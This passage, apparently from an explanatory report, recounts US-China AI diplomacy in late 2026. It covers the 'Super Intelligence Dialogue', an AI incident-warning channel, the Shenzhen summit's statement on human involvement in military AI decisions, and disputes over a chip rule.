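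Governments have promised much less. In late September, after Trump and Xi met in Washington, the United States and China agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the Trump administration's name for AI. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two countries also agreed on a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the analyst Paul Triolo says each government would first have to make its own companies report incidents, and then decide which ones are serious enough to pass on. McGuire thought the September agreements might already be close to the most the relationship could bear.

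On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the dialogue to include an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release, and the Shenzhen summit to carry it forward, according to the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new chip rule took effect. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Bessent said afterwards they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. The Chinese account included a promise of more cooperation on AI. It is unclear whether the dialogue held a formal session by its deadline, and neither leader announced inspections or any limit on training.

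Beijing has threatened countermeasures against the chip rule. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in Miami in December, and their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.
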